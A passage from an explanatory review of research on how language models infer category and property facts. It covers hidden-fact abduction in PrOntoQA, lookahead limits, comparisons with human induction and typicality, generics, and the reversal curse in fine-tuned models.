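In PrOntoQA, everything the model needs is in the prompt. Sun and Saparov kept the invented categories but removed some of the facts, and asked for the simplest hypotheses that would explain a set of observations. Here are the three kinds of problem in their easiest form:

| Missing fact | Stated in the prompt | Observed | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
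| Property | Amy, Pamela and Jerry are dalpists | All three are rainy | Dalpists are rainy |
| Membership | Dalpists are liquid, rainy and brown | Jerry is liquid, rainy and brown | Jerry is a dalpist |
| Subclass link | Amy, Pamela and Jerry are dalpists | All three are rompuses | Dalpists are rompuses |

They scored the answers in three ways. An answer is weakly correct if it explains every observation, and strongly correct if it matches the hidden facts exactly. The third score, quality, measures how much work each hypothesis does:

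quality = average uses per hypothesis in the model's answer ÷ average uses per hypothesis in the hidden answer

A hypothesis has one "use" each time it appears in the proof of an observation. An answer that leaves an observation unexplained scores 0. Suppose the hidden facts are that Fae is a tiger, that all mammals are hairy and that all rodents are mammals, and the proofs use each of them three times. A model gets the first two right but replaces the third with "all rats are mammals" and "all squirrels are mammals", and adds that all cats are hairy. Its five hypotheses have 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 uses, an average of 2. The hidden facts average 3, so the quality score is 2/3. When three people chose the best of three hypotheses for 100 questions, the score matched their majority choice 79% of the time, compared with 51% for a rule based on length.

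With one hidden fact and a tree of height 1, all the models scored above 80% on all three kinds of problem. Accuracy generally fell as the trees grew taller, but it fell least on membership problems, and this difference was clearest for Gemma 3 27B.

A published membership problem of height 4 illustrates Sun and Saparov's explanation that a model can solve such problems without using the hierarchy. Michael is fruity, moderate and translucent. The prompt states that dalpists are fruity and moderate, that shumples are translucent, and, in scattered sentences, that shumples are twimpees, twimpees are sarpers and sarpers are dalpists. The answer is that Michael is a shumple. But "translucent" occurs in only one of the stated facts, so a model can find that sentence and write "Michael is a shumple" without using the chain from shumple to dalpist.

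In the subclass problem, Amy, Pamela and Jerry are all rompuses. Amy and Pamela are shumples, and Jerry is a dalpist. None of the other stated facts mentions rompuses, so the model can't look up the answer. It has to trace Amy and Pamela up through twimpee and sarper to dalpist, the category they share with Jerry, and infer that every dalpist is a rompus. Inferring a property takes the same search. Sun and Saparov offer the explanation only as a possibility, but the problems support it.

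They then hid several facts at once. The numbers of facts and observations are averages per problem. The accuracies are for models released up to early 2025, tested without solved examples in the prompt.

| Height | Stated facts | Observations | Hidden facts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 3.0 | above 80% |
| 2 | 14.0 | 11.8 | 3.5 | below 50%, except GPT-4o |
| 3 | 25.5 | 15.2 | 4.6 | lower still |
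| 4 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 6.6 | weak: at least 20%; strong: very low |

Some of this decline is expected because the model has more hidden facts to find. A model that finds each hidden fact 93% of the time will find all three about 80% of the time, but all six or seven only about 62% of the time. This can't explain the sharp drop between heights 1 and 2, where the number of hidden facts hardly changes. Sun and Saparov found that drop surprising and attribute it to the interaction of several hypotheses with the shape of the tree. A simpler explanation may be that a tree of height 1 has only one category, so the model has no subclass links to follow until height 2.

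The fine-tuning results fit this reading. Training Qwen3-4B on similar problems raised its strong accuracy by 11 points at height 1 but by only 1.5 points at height 4. Including eight solved examples in the prompt helped at heights 3 and 4 when the examples came from trees of the same height as the test problem, but examples with a single category made no significant difference.

A later revision of the study added GPT-5.4 and o3, two OpenAI reasoning models that write a long chain of thought before they answer. They did better than Llama 3 70B at every height, and their weak accuracy was often close to 100% in the shorter trees. Their strong accuracy was noticeably lower and fell faster with height. So these models can usually explain what they observe, but not always with the simplest hypotheses. For instance, they might write that gompers are rainy and that dropants are rainy, even though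 every dropant is a gomper.

### What newer reasoning models have solved

Short deductions from stated premises are no longer much of a challenge for language models. RoBERTa scored 99.7% on them in 2020 after training, and reasoning models can handle considerably longer ones without special training. GPT-5.4's results suggest that inferring hidden facts is only partly solved. No 2026 frontier model appears to have a published score on Leap-of-Thought or PrOntoQA, but reasoning models could easily handle five-step deductions by 2025.

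A perfect score on PrOntoQA would mean that a model can apply stated category links to an individual whatever the categories are called, which usefully rules out recall. It wouldn't show whether the model can retrieve the right link when the prompt doesn't state it, which was the difficulty in Leap-of-Thought. It also wouldn't show how the model handles exceptions, such as penguins to the rule that birds fly, because every rule in PrOntoQA is strict.

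PrOntoQA's forks are also easy. Each category has one parent and at most one property, so the model only has to check whether that property is the one in the question. If not, it should go up. Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, made the forks harder. Consider one of their smaller problems, in which Fae is inesam and the goal is to prove that Fae is detmi:

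- Inesam implies appddi, and appddi implies moeodf.
- Inesam also implies imuack, and imuack implies detmi.

The model has to write only the next line, "Fae is imuack". To rule out appddi, it must look two steps ahead. Rameshkumar and colleagues call this number of steps the lookahead. They generated problems with lookaheads from 2 to 800 and up to 16 branches at the start.

The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3 started to fail between lookaheads of 10 and 64. Accuracy settled at around one half with two branches and around one quarter with four, so the models were in effect guessing. Length limits don't explain the failures, because on the same problems written as lists of numbered links, R1 and o3-mini rarely reached their limits and even tended to write less as the lookahead grew. Rameshkumar and colleagues read 20 of R1's chains of thought that had ended in "no path". In 15 of them,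 R1 had overlooked a link that was in the list, which is more a failure to find the right line in a very long prompt than a failure of logic.

This hardly matters for questions about Luna, because few everyday taxonomies are deeper than the seven ranks from house sparrow to animal. It matters more for mathematics, where half of the proofs in one large collection have more than about 16 lines. These models date from early 2025, and their successors may well look further ahead. A current model that can run code could turn the sentences into a graph and search it.

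The limit isn't fixed even for very small models. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026) trained models to name the next step immediately, without a chain of thought. They started with short lookaheads and raised the maximum by eight whenever the model reached 98% accuracy. Qwen3-0.6B eventually got 98% of problems right with lookaheads of up to 256. With the same amount of training but all difficulties mixed from the start, it stayed at about 45%, no better than choosing between two branches at random.

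Progress slowed as training continued, and Huang and colleagues estimate that each model has a maximum lookahead. Their estimates for three Pythia models, with 0.4, 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, are 51, 82 and 235. The gradual training also helped with problems in ordinary language. On ProofWriter, another test that states all its premises, Qwen3-1.7B scored 14.3 points higher after gradual training than after the same amount of mixed training.

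## Similarity, typicality and exceptions: models compared with people

The tests so far scored answers against a taxonomy or logic, which people don't follow very strictly. People are less willing to extend a property of birds to penguins than to robins, and they sometimes accept both premises of a chained inference but reject its conclusion. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they may do the same. In that case, an answer that looks like a failed inference may be the one most people would give.

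### How people confirm that a robin is a bird

In 1969, Quillian and Allan Collins timed people to test whether human memory works like a semantic network. Their subjects read short sentences such as "a robin is a bird" and pressed a button to say whether each was true. If people move from node to node like the program that looked up whether Luna breathes, each extra link should take time, so confirming that an Airedale is an animal should take longer than confirming that it is a dog. They found such a distance effect, and most cognition textbooks still print a version of their diagram.

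Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic's *Semantic Memory Redux* reviews later studies, which often failed to find the effect or found it and explained it differently. A plain network also can't represent typicality. Robins and penguins are both one link below Bird, but people consider robins better examples of birds and are faster to confirm that a robin is a bird.

A rival theory proposed that people compare the features of the two concepts without using the links, so they judge an Airedale to be an animal because it moves, breathes and reproduces. This theory predicts that people will confirm typical members faster, with no distance effect. They could even confirm "a penguin is an animal" faster than "a penguin is a bird" if penguins have more in common with the typical animal than with the typical bird.

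Many people have memorised that whales are mammals, so familiar categories are a poor test of whether people infer category membership. Murphy and colleagues therefore taught people new hierarchies, using coloured shapes, artificial bugs and invented names. In three of their four experiments, response times didn't match the network's predictions. The distance effect appeared in the other experiment, where people learned the hierarchy as pairs of invented category names. Murphy and colleagues conclude that people can store a hierarchy and draw inferences from it, but find this difficult and avoid it when they can.

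People can clearly infer properties from category membership alone. If all you know about a muffelet is that it is a kind of dog, you will assume that it barks and has four legs. You know no features of muffelets to compare, so you must have inferred this from the category. COMPS puts language models in the same position by using made-up words such as "wug".

### From robins to sparrows, and to ostriches

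In *Category-based induction* (1990), Osherson, Wilkie and colleagues studied how far people extend a property they know nothing about. The table shows some of the patterns they described. "Robins → birds" stands for the argument "robins have property P, therefore birds have property P".

| Pattern | People usually find this argument stronger | ... than this one |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | robins and blue jays → sparrows | robins and blue jays → geese |
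| Typicality | robins → birds | penguins → birds |
| Diversity | hippos and hamsters → mammals | hippos and rhinos → mammals |
| Asymmetry | mice → bats | bats → mice |
| Non-monotonicity | flies → bees | flies and orangutans → bees |
| Inclusion fallacy | robins → birds | robins → ostriches |

Similarity alone can't explain all of these. Osherson and colleagues therefore added a second quantity, coverage, which is how well the premises represent the smallest category that contains both them and the conclusion:

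strength = α × similarity + (1 − α) × coverage

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. For flies and bees, the smallest common category is insects, and a fly is a reasonable sample of insects. Adding orangutans widens the category to animals. A fly and an orangutan are a poor sample of all animals, so the argument gets weaker even though it has more evidence.

The last row of the table is different because people who rate "all birds" as more probable than "all ostriches" are making a mistake in probability. If every bird has the property, then every ostrich has it, so "all birds" can't be more probable. Reading "birds have property P" as a generic, with ostriches as an exception, doesn't rescue their answer, because Osherson and colleagues define their arguments as being about all members of a category.

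These patterns are robust among American college students, but some don't generalise well to other populations. A researcher comparing a model with people therefore has to choose which population to use.

### A car seat is a chair, but is it furniture?

Hampton (1982), in *A demonstration of intransitivity in natural categories*, looked for cases where transitivity fails. He asked 20 students whether various objects were chairs, beds, lamps, shelves or cases, and whether they were furniture. Half of them rated a car seat as a chair but not as furniture, although all 20 had agreed that a chair is furniture. In a second experiment with other categories, 15 students counted clocks as furniture, and 14 of them said Big Ben is a clock but not furniture.

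About 22% of the judgements in the first experiment were intransitive in this way, and 21% in the second. Hampton chose the objects to produce such judgements, so these figures don't measure how common they are in everyday life.

One objection is that "lamp" may have two meanings, one for household lamps and one that includes car headlights. Students who keep to the household meaning should then say that a headlight is neither a lamp nor furniture. Hampton checked this for the 44 objects on which students were most divided. Among the answers that were not intransitive, 230 rejected both categories, as expected from double meanings, but 232 accepted both. For example, 8 of the 20 students called the car seat both a chair and furniture. Hampton concludes that double meanings could explain at most half of the objects.

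His own explanation is that people hear "a chair is furniture" as "chairs are typically furniture". A car seat shares some features with chairs, such as having a back and being something to sit on. Chairs share other features with furniture, such as having legs and standing in homes. These two sets of features hardly overlap, so little connects the car seat with furniture. On this view, the students "were not behaving illogically". In the second experiment, he asked again about clocks and furniture after the students had seen the counterexamples, and they showed no sign of changing their minds. He expected most to say no if asked whether *all* chairs are furniture, but he didn't test this.

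In *Extending the Domain of a Feature-based Model of Property Induction*, Steven Sloman ties the strength of an argument to the proportion of the conclusion category's features that the premise categories share. Robins have most of the features people associate with birds, while penguins lack some prominent ones. People should therefore extend a property of birds more readily to robins than to penguins, without consulting a hierarchy. In 1998, he found that people do judge this way, even when they agree that penguins are birds. He concluded that they might not use stored taxonomies at all, but only compute similarities that usually lead to the same answers.

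### Separating category from similarity in a model

*Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, 2024) tests the same question in language models, namely whether they infer properties from category membership alone. COMPS, an earlier project led by Misra, assumed that a wug said to be a robin should inherit all the properties of robins.

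They asked about invented properties, as in "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" For each of 44 wider categories, they took all its members from a large set of everyday objects and added an equal number of non-members, half very similar to the category and half very dissimilar. This gave 4,032 pairs of a category and an object. They measured similarity in two ways, one based on how words are used and the other on which of three objects people picked as the odd one out.

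In these pairs, the item more similar to the category is often not the one that belongs to it. By the measure based on word use, a headlight is more similar to "vehicle" (0.82) than a hot-air balloon is (0.59). By the measure based on people's choices, a bee is more similar to "bird" (0.92) than a penguin is (0.82).

The table gives the results for the second measure. The first two columns concern the models' answers, and the last two concern interventions on their activations.

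| Model | Answers that follow the taxonomy (%) | Correlation of "yes" with similarity | Interventions that worked, all pairs (%) | Interventions that worked, hard pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 79 | 0.59 | 80 | 63 |
| Mistral 7B | 80 | 0.62 | 83 | 65 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79 | 0.68 | 80 | 63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85 | 0.65 | 85 | 67 |

The models mostly extended the property to members and not to outsiders, but they were also more likely to answer "yes" when the item was similar to the category. The correlations in the table exaggerate the effect of similarity. Members are usually more similar to the category than outsiders are, so even a model that followed the taxonomy perfectly would show a positive correlation.

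Separating members from outsiders gives a better comparison. Within each group, the models gave "yes" a higher probability when similarity was high. At both high and low similarity, however, this probability usually averaged above one half for members and rarely did for outsiders. Category membership therefore influenced the answer more than similarity did, and similarity raised or lowered the models' confidence in it.

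When the question switched properties halfway, as in "birds are daxable" followed by "robins have feps", the models preferred "no" at least 83% of the time, so they weren't simply answering "yes" to related words.

### What the interventions add

Behaviour alone can't show whether a model computes membership and similarity separately. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore changed the models' activations directly:

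1. Run the model on a question with unrelated nouns, such as fruit and puppies. It should answer "no".
2. Run it on a question with related nouns, such as toys and dolls, and record its activations.
3. Repeat the first run, but replace one part of the activations with the same part from the second run.
4. Check whether the answer changes to "yes".

If that part encodes "B is a kind of A", the answer should follow the nouns in the second question. A training procedure searched for the part where this worked best. It was at the last token of the second noun in both models, around layer 10 in Mistral 7B and in layers 10 to 20 in Gemma 2 9B. As a control, the procedure was trained to produce the arbitrary words "chart" and "view" instead of "yes" and "no". It always did worse, so the main result wasn't just a product of the training.

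They then tested the same interventions only on the hard pairs, which consist of dissimilar members and similar outsiders. If the part encoded only membership, the success rate should have stayed the same, but it dropped by 17 or 18 percentage points. In another version, they trained the procedure only on pairs where category and similarity agreed, so it could have learned to track either one, and it tended to track similarity.

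Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that category membership and similarity are "fundamentally entangled" in the models. That is a strong phrase for this evidence. With the similarity measure based on word use, the drop was only 3 to 5 points. If the models themselves get more of the hard pairs wrong, that would also cause some drop, because copying a wrong internal judgement into another question makes the answer there wrong too. The interventions show that the activations that determine the answer also respond to similarity, but they don't rule out a representation of categories elsewhere in the model that is less affected by it.

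It's also unclear how human-like this behaviour is. Sloman compared robins with penguins, but he never asked people about non-birds such as bats. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that people, as the models seem to, may use the category to decide whether a property carries over and similarity to decide how confident to be. Nobody appears to have published the test for a 2026 frontier model.

### Do models share our sense of what is typical?

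*Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (2021) tested early language models for the typicality effects seen in people. It measured whether the models assigned a higher probability to "a robin is a bird" than to the same sentence about a less typical bird, and whether they extended new properties to a whole category more readily from typical members than from less typical ones. The models showed only modest effects in both tests, which the study attributes to the difficulty of learning human-like categories from text alone.

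*Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models* (2023) compared models' probabilities with the typicality rankings that Eleanor Rosch collected from people in 1975, and found significant correlations in nearly all categories. Models like BERT became less certain as the items became less typical, which the paper describes as human-like, but models that process text from left to right showed the opposite pattern. Most of today's chat models also process text from left to right, so the similarity to people may be superficial.

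Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023), in *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*, returned to Osherson's patterns, asking 120 people, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 which of two arguments about mammals, birds or vehicles was stronger. GPT-3.5 often differed from people. GPT-4's judgements broadly matched people's on every pattern except non-monotonicity, the case where adding orangutans weakens the argument about bees. For most of the patterns, though, Han and colleagues had selected the pairs for which Osherson's theory predicted the largest difference in strength, so the results are better evidence about clear cases than about subtle ones.

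A much newer study suggests that models now favour typical examples more than people do. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models, some as recent as GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, to name one member of each of 95 categories. When asked for a tree, the models answered "oak" 95% of the time, whereas 31% of American undergraduates in an older study thought of an oak first. Across the 20 categories the two studies share, the most common answer accounted for 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's. Orange was the first fruit for 14% of people but only 3 of the models' 828 answers.

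Word frequency doesn't explain this. The models' favourite was the most frequent word among their answers in only 14 of the categories, and they hardly ever named "potato" as a vegetable, although it is a more frequent word than their favourite, "carrot". Fine-tuning seems to strengthen an existing preference. Parikh found that three open models already tended to rank the common favourite first before fine-tuning, and that the first stage of fine-tuning made them much more likely to give it.

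The two procedures differed, since the students listed as many examples as they could and Parikh counted only the first. Naming an oak also differs from judging it a better example of a tree than a palm, so a model that always names oaks might still rate palms exactly as people do.

### Generics and their exceptions

Most everyday knowledge about categories comes as generics, such as "birds fly", and a reasoner needs to know when they don't hold. Tammet could not find a large knowledge base from which a program could derive that birds fly but penguins don't. *Penguins Don't Fly* (2022) sorts generics into three types, gives each a logical form, and uses these forms as templates to generate instantiations, such as "owls can fly", and exceptions, such as "penguins can't fly".

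In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025) tested 28 models from 2023 and 2024 on twenty patterns of default reasoning, including the Nixon diamond and the penguin. They used 20 examples of each pattern and matching versions with nonsense words such as "zarpies". They also cite Leidinger and colleagues (2024) among the studies that found models' reasoning with generics to be partly nonmonotonic.

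On the 15 patterns that experts don't dispute, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered about 96% of the questions correctly and an early version of GPT-4 about 94%, where guessing would give 50%. Asking for a chain of thought lowered the scores of the better models by 11 points on average. When Kirkpatrick and Sterken read the wrong answers, they found models treating "birds fly" as a claim about every bird, or requiring strict deduction when the question asked only for a reasonable inference. But both versions of GPT-4o improved with a chain of thought, one by 17 points, so the problem may not affect newer models that reason before every answer. Nobody seems to have repeated the test on 2026 models.

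They also checked whether models notice the difference between "cats" and "all cats". These are the averages for all 28 models on the simplest pattern:

| Premises | Question | Right answer | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats are cute. Chuck is a cat. | Can we defeasibly infer that Chuck is cute? | yes | 80.5 |
| Cats are cute. Chuck is a cat. | Does it deductively follow that Chuck is cute? | no | 25.1 |
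| All cats are cute. Chuck is a cat. | Does it deductively follow that Chuck is cute? | yes | 74.8 |

A model that always answered "yes" would score 100, 0 and 100, and the average scores tend toward that pattern. Always answering "yes" can't explain all of the averages, because models usually answered "no" correctly when the prompt stated that the individual was an exception. Still, a high score on the first question doesn't show that a model treats "cats are cute" as allowing exceptions.

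The answer key comes from experts in logic, and people don't always agree with it. Suppose dogs are hairy, dogs have four legs, and Fido is a dog with three legs. The experts conclude that Fido is hairy, since the number of legs has nothing to do with hair. People often resist such inferences once they know that an individual is exceptional in some other way, but a model that did the same would lose points.

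### Birds fly, and Pip is a penguin

Given the premises "Birds fly" and "Pip is a penguin," the answer to whether Pip flies depends on the standard applied and on how much the prompt states. No study covered here tested people on this exact case, but anyone who knows what a penguin is would probably give the answer in the last column.

| Premises | Classical logic, reading "birds fly" as "every bird flies" | Default reasoning from the premises alone | Most people |
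|---|---|---|---|
| Birds fly. Pip is a penguin. | no conclusion | no conclusion | Pip doesn't fly |
| The same, and penguins are birds. | Pip flies | Pip flies | Pip doesn't fly |
| The same, and penguins don't fly. | contradiction | Pip doesn't fly | Pip doesn't fly |

In the second row, people's answer differs from those of both kinds of formal reasoning, and people are right about penguins. A test that asked "Does Pip fly?" and counted only "yes" as correct would penalize a model for knowing that penguins don't fly. The question has to state which standard applies. "Does it follow with certainty?", "Is it a reasonable conclusion from these statements alone?" and "Does Pip actually fly?" are all fair questions, but each needs its own answer key. If the test isn't meant to measure background knowledge, it helps to replace penguins with an invented bird. It also helps to ask again after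 adding "penguins don't fly", because a good default reasoner should then change its answer.

Even a precise question can have a correct answer that seems odd. In one of Kirkpatrick and Sterken's patterns, the premises are that all birds fly, that Tweety is a bird, and that Tweety doesn't fly, and the question is whether it deductively follows that Tweety flies. The keyed answer is "yes", which is right in classical logic because anything follows from contradictory premises. The models averaged 7% on this version. Most people would presumably also answer "no" or point out the contradiction, and a test could allow for that by including "the premises conflict" as an option.

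Rodriguez and colleagues' questions have a similar gap, because the model could only choose between "yes" and "no". If fruit is daxable, nothing follows about puppies, so the strictly correct answer is "unknown". Where people disagree, as they did about the car seat, scoring against a single right answer will count many of them as wrong. Comparing the model's probabilities with the proportion of people who gave each answer is fairer.

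### Error or competence?

Suppose a model is told that birds are daxable and concludes confidently that robins are too, but doubts that penguins are. The best defence of this answer is that "birds are daxable" is a generic, a generalisation that allows exceptions, and an unusual bird is more likely to be an exception. The same caution protects against faulty category links. A system that strictly combined "a car seat is a chair" with "a chair is furniture" would classify car seats as furniture, much as the Unified Medical Language System misclassified tuberculous Addison's disease.

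The best argument against relying on similarity is that many statements are not generics. A law that applies to every vehicle applies to a hot-air balloon as much as to a car, and it doesn't apply to a headlight. A model that relies on similarity could get both the balloon and the headlight wrong. The fact that people reason the same way doesn't justify it, since people also commit the inclusion fallacy. Han and colleagues included that fallacy in their comparison but doubted that AI models should be expected to reproduce it.

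Both arguments are right, but about different sentences. Doubting that penguins are daxable is an error after "every bird is daxable" but reasonable after "birds are daxable". The prompts in Rodriguez and colleagues' study had no "every", so some of the answers they scored as departures from the taxonomy may have been sensible. Kirkpatrick and Sterken's results are stronger evidence against the models, because the models' answers often stayed the same when the wording changed. Their study didn't vary typicality, though. Nobody appears to have run the test that would settle the matter, which is to ask both people and current models about robins and penguins, once with "birds" and once with "every bird".

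## Teaching models new category facts and testing what follows

A correct answer about a familiar category may come from memory instead of inference. Tests like PrOntoQA avoid this problem by putting invented facts in the prompt, but then the model can reread the premises while it answers. To find out whether a model draws conclusions from facts it has learned, researchers have to teach it new facts, leave out some of their consequences, and test it on those.

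### The reversal curse

The simplest consequence to leave out is the same fact in the opposite order. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about people who don't exist, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They included 30 paraphrases of each fact, all in the same order. These are the percentages of exactly right answers for the largest model:

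| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

Given the description of the film, the model assigned Daphne Barrington's name no higher a probability than a random name from the training data. A larger dataset didn't help, and neither did adding other facts in both orders. GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. However, models easily reverse a fact when it is in the prompt.

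Experiments from 2026 found that the failure seen in GPT-3 and GPT-4 also occurs in two newer models, Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, after ordinary fine-tuning.

"Cats are mammals" implies "mammals include cats", but not "mammals are cats". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) gives the general rule that if the training text states A R B, the valid reversal is B R⁻¹ A, where R⁻¹ is the inverse relation. Merely swapping A and B may produce a false statement. A good test of reversal therefore checks that a model accepts "mammals include cats" and rejects "mammals are cats".

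The direction of training probably causes the reversal curse. Learning to predict the next word in "cats are a type of mammal" trains a model to produce "mammal" after "cat", but not "cat" after "mammal". *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves this for a simplified model, in which one block of a weight matrix stores the forward facts and a second block would have to store the reversed ones. Training on forward facts alone leaves the second block at zero. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) also attributes the curse to word order, and reports that the models in its experiments had no difficulty with inverse relations themselves. Once the training data contained both orders, forward and reverse accuracy were nearly the same.

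Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, gave Gemma 3 4B practice at working out the first name in a fact from the rest, without writing out any reversed sentences. They showed it each fact with some of the words hidden, sometimes including the first name, and then showed it the complete fact. The model then answered 45% of the reversed questions about the fictional celebrities correctly, compared with almost none after ordinary training. When they never hid the first name, the score fell to zero. Even the improved model seems to store the two directions separately. A probe could not distinguish between the step from a fact to its reverse and the step to an unrelated fact, although a nonlinear connection might still exist.

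### A real taxonomy under false names

A film director who doesn't exist has few connections to anything else in a model's training. Categories have many. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, took 110 real categories of animals and objects, with their real properties and relations, and replaced all the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words. Dogs became "gruds", mammals became "abmes", and "warm-blooded" became "rony". The structure is that of the real world, but no model can have read about it. They turned the facts into 2,200 short articles that vaguely resemble Wikipedia entries, and tested four things:

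| Test | What the articles state | What the question is about |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | Gruds are a type of abme | The same fact in other words |
| Reversal | Gruds are a type of abme | Abmes include gruds |
| Syllogism | Gruds are abmes, and abmes are rony | Gruds are rony |
| Held-out category | Gruds are abmes, and nothing else about gruds | Everything that follows about gruds |

The wrong options used properties that belonged to something else in the articles. If the right answer was "gruds are rony", a wrong one might be "gruds are zept", because in the articles telk are zept. A model therefore couldn't find the answer by picking the most familiar word.

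Lampinen and colleagues gave the same facts to Gemini 1.5 Flash in three ways:

- Fine-tuning: they trained the model on the articles.
- In-context: they put the articles in the prompt.
- Augmented fine-tuning: they first had a model read the articles in its prompt and write down rephrasings, reversals and other inferences, then added those to the training data.

The model generally did better with the articles in its prompt than after plain fine-tuning, especially on reversals and syllogisms. Augmented fine-tuning often did better still. This makes sense because the model is good at making inferences from articles in its prompt, and fine-tuning then only has to store the results. The drawback is that someone has to generate the conclusions before anyone asks about them.

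Plain fine-tuning also did somewhat better than chance on the reversals, though it had failed completely on those about the fictional celebrities. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that if the model has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, the wings may be enough for it to associate eagles with birds. It could then complete "eagles are a type of ..." correctly without really reversing the statement it learned.

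The celebrity test offered four names, so guessing would have been right a quarter of the time, but the fine-tuned model scored near zero. It always chose a name it had been trained to produce, regardless of the description. The apparent failure to infer is therefore partly a strong bias toward those names.

### Why the held-out categories stayed hard

The held-out categories remained difficult, and putting the articles in the prompt hardly helped. Lampinen and colleagues attribute the difficulty to these questions having fewer other cues. In the ordinary syllogism test, the articles contain several facts about gruds, perhaps including that they have fur. Other furry things in the articles are rony, so a model can associate gruds with "rony" without using the fact that gruds are abmes. If the articles' only fact about gruds is that they are abmes, the model has to use it.

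This explains the fine-tuning results well and suggests that the syllogism scores overstate how well the model chains facts together. It is less convincing for the in-context results, because a model given "gruds are abmes" and "abmes are rony" in its prompt should be able to combine them. The set-up may partly explain those results. With their largest datasets, Lampinen and colleagues put only one in eight documents in the prompt, because many facts appeared more than once. If they did so here, the single fact about gruds may often have been missing. Nonsense words also seem to make long prompts harder to use, since in-context performance on the celebrity data dropped considerably when the researchers replaced the names with nonsense.

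The experiments covered only one family of models, Gemini 1.5, from 2024. In-context learning also wasn't better at every model size, since the smaller Flash-8B did worse on syllogisms with the articles in its prompt than after plain fine-tuning.

### Training a model to reason about what it has learned

Newer models can write a long chain of thought, so they could recall the relevant facts first and combine them afterwards. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to do this:

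1. They fine-tuned it on 7,140 documents about an invented taxonomy.
2. They fine-tuned it on a few examples of good reasoning about such facts. A separate model, which had the right answers, wrote these from just 10 questions.
3. They used reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes successful attempts more likely. The model attempted 974 questions, and correct answers earned a reward.

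The comparison models also received reinforcement learning but had to answer without a chain of thought. Including this training matters to the comparison because reinforcement learning alone improved their scores.

This taxonomy was much simpler than the one with 110 categories. It had seven categories, copied 50 times under different names, for 350 in total. Chaudhry and colleagues kept it simple because the model now had to list every correct answer instead of choosing between options, and a deeper taxonomy would have had too many correct answers. They scored the lists with F1.

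The reasoning model did about as well on syllogisms as a model with all the documents in its prompt, and much better than a model trained with augmented fine-tuning. To work out whether gruds are rony, the reasoning model can write down that gruds are abmes, then recall that abmes are rony. With both facts in its context, it can combine them easily.

The study also explains part of the puzzle about held-out categories by separating questions that start from the category from questions whose answer is the category. When the model is asked what is true of gruds, it can recall that they are abmes and draw further conclusions from that. Reasoning helped a great deal on these questions. But to say which things are abmes, the model has to get from "abme" to "grud", and it has only learned to get from "grud" to "abme". So a held-out category can pose the reversal problem as well as the problem of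 chaining facts.

To test whether the ability carried over to new facts, Chaudhry and colleagues fine-tuned the models on a second taxonomy with different names, without writing augmented data for it or doing reinforcement learning on it. The augmented model did no better there than plain fine-tuning, while the reasoning model did about as well as on the first taxonomy. This is the study's strongest result because it suggests that the model learned a method and not just a set of answers. Five of the second taxonomy's seven categories had a changed property, such as an ability instead of an attribute, but its depth and number of branches were the same as the first's, so the method may work less well on taxonomies with a different shape.

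### Why strict reversals stayed weak

In a strict reversal, no other facts lead to the answer. A chain of thought can combine only the facts that the model recalls. If the model needs the word "grud" to recall "gruds are abmes", it can't recall that fact when it starts from "abme". The reasoning model scored well below in-context learning on such questions. Augmented fine-tuning did better on the first taxonomy, probably because the augmented data contained the test questions almost word for word, but it lost this advantage on the second.

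On the fictional celebrities, the reasoning model worked around the problem by proposing a name, recalling the description that went with it, and comparing that description with the question. When it had to name the free-diver who swam with the Kraken, it considered and rejected many other characters, including an architect, a hoverboard racer and the first person to walk on Mars. Each step uses a fact in the order the model learned it, so the model never has to reverse one.

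This works only if the model produces the right name, so Chaudhry and colleagues had trained it to produce random names from the list of 120. The model's checks were also unreliable, and its accuracy on the first attempt was low. Accuracy improved with more attempts, whereas plain fine-tuning still failed after 16. A model can feasibly go through 120 names, but not every species of beetle to find one with a certain property.

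Another solution is to put the original text back into the prompt. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) compares this with human and animal memory of particular experiences. In a classic experiment, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water in a maze, but when they were hungry later, they ran to the right place. Language models mostly learn what helps with the task at hand. From "Plato taught Aristotle" they learn to answer whom Plato taught, but not who taught Aristotle. Models did better on such questions when the researchers retrieved the relevant training example for them. The researchers made sure the right example was always retrieved, whereas a real system would have to find it. That may be fairly easy for a strict reversal, because a text search for "Aristotle" finds the sentence whichever name comes first.

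### Eight invented creatures

The fine-tuning experiments add facts to a finished model, but Sobotka and colleagues added theirs during pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from general text. They resumed training partly trained Pythia and OLMo 2 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. For 5,000 steps, they included sentences about eight invented creatures, including ruper and bisder, in every batch.

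The taxonomy is a tree with three levels that splits in two at each level. Each creature has six shared properties, two from each level, and the closer two creatures are in the tree, the more of these they have in common:

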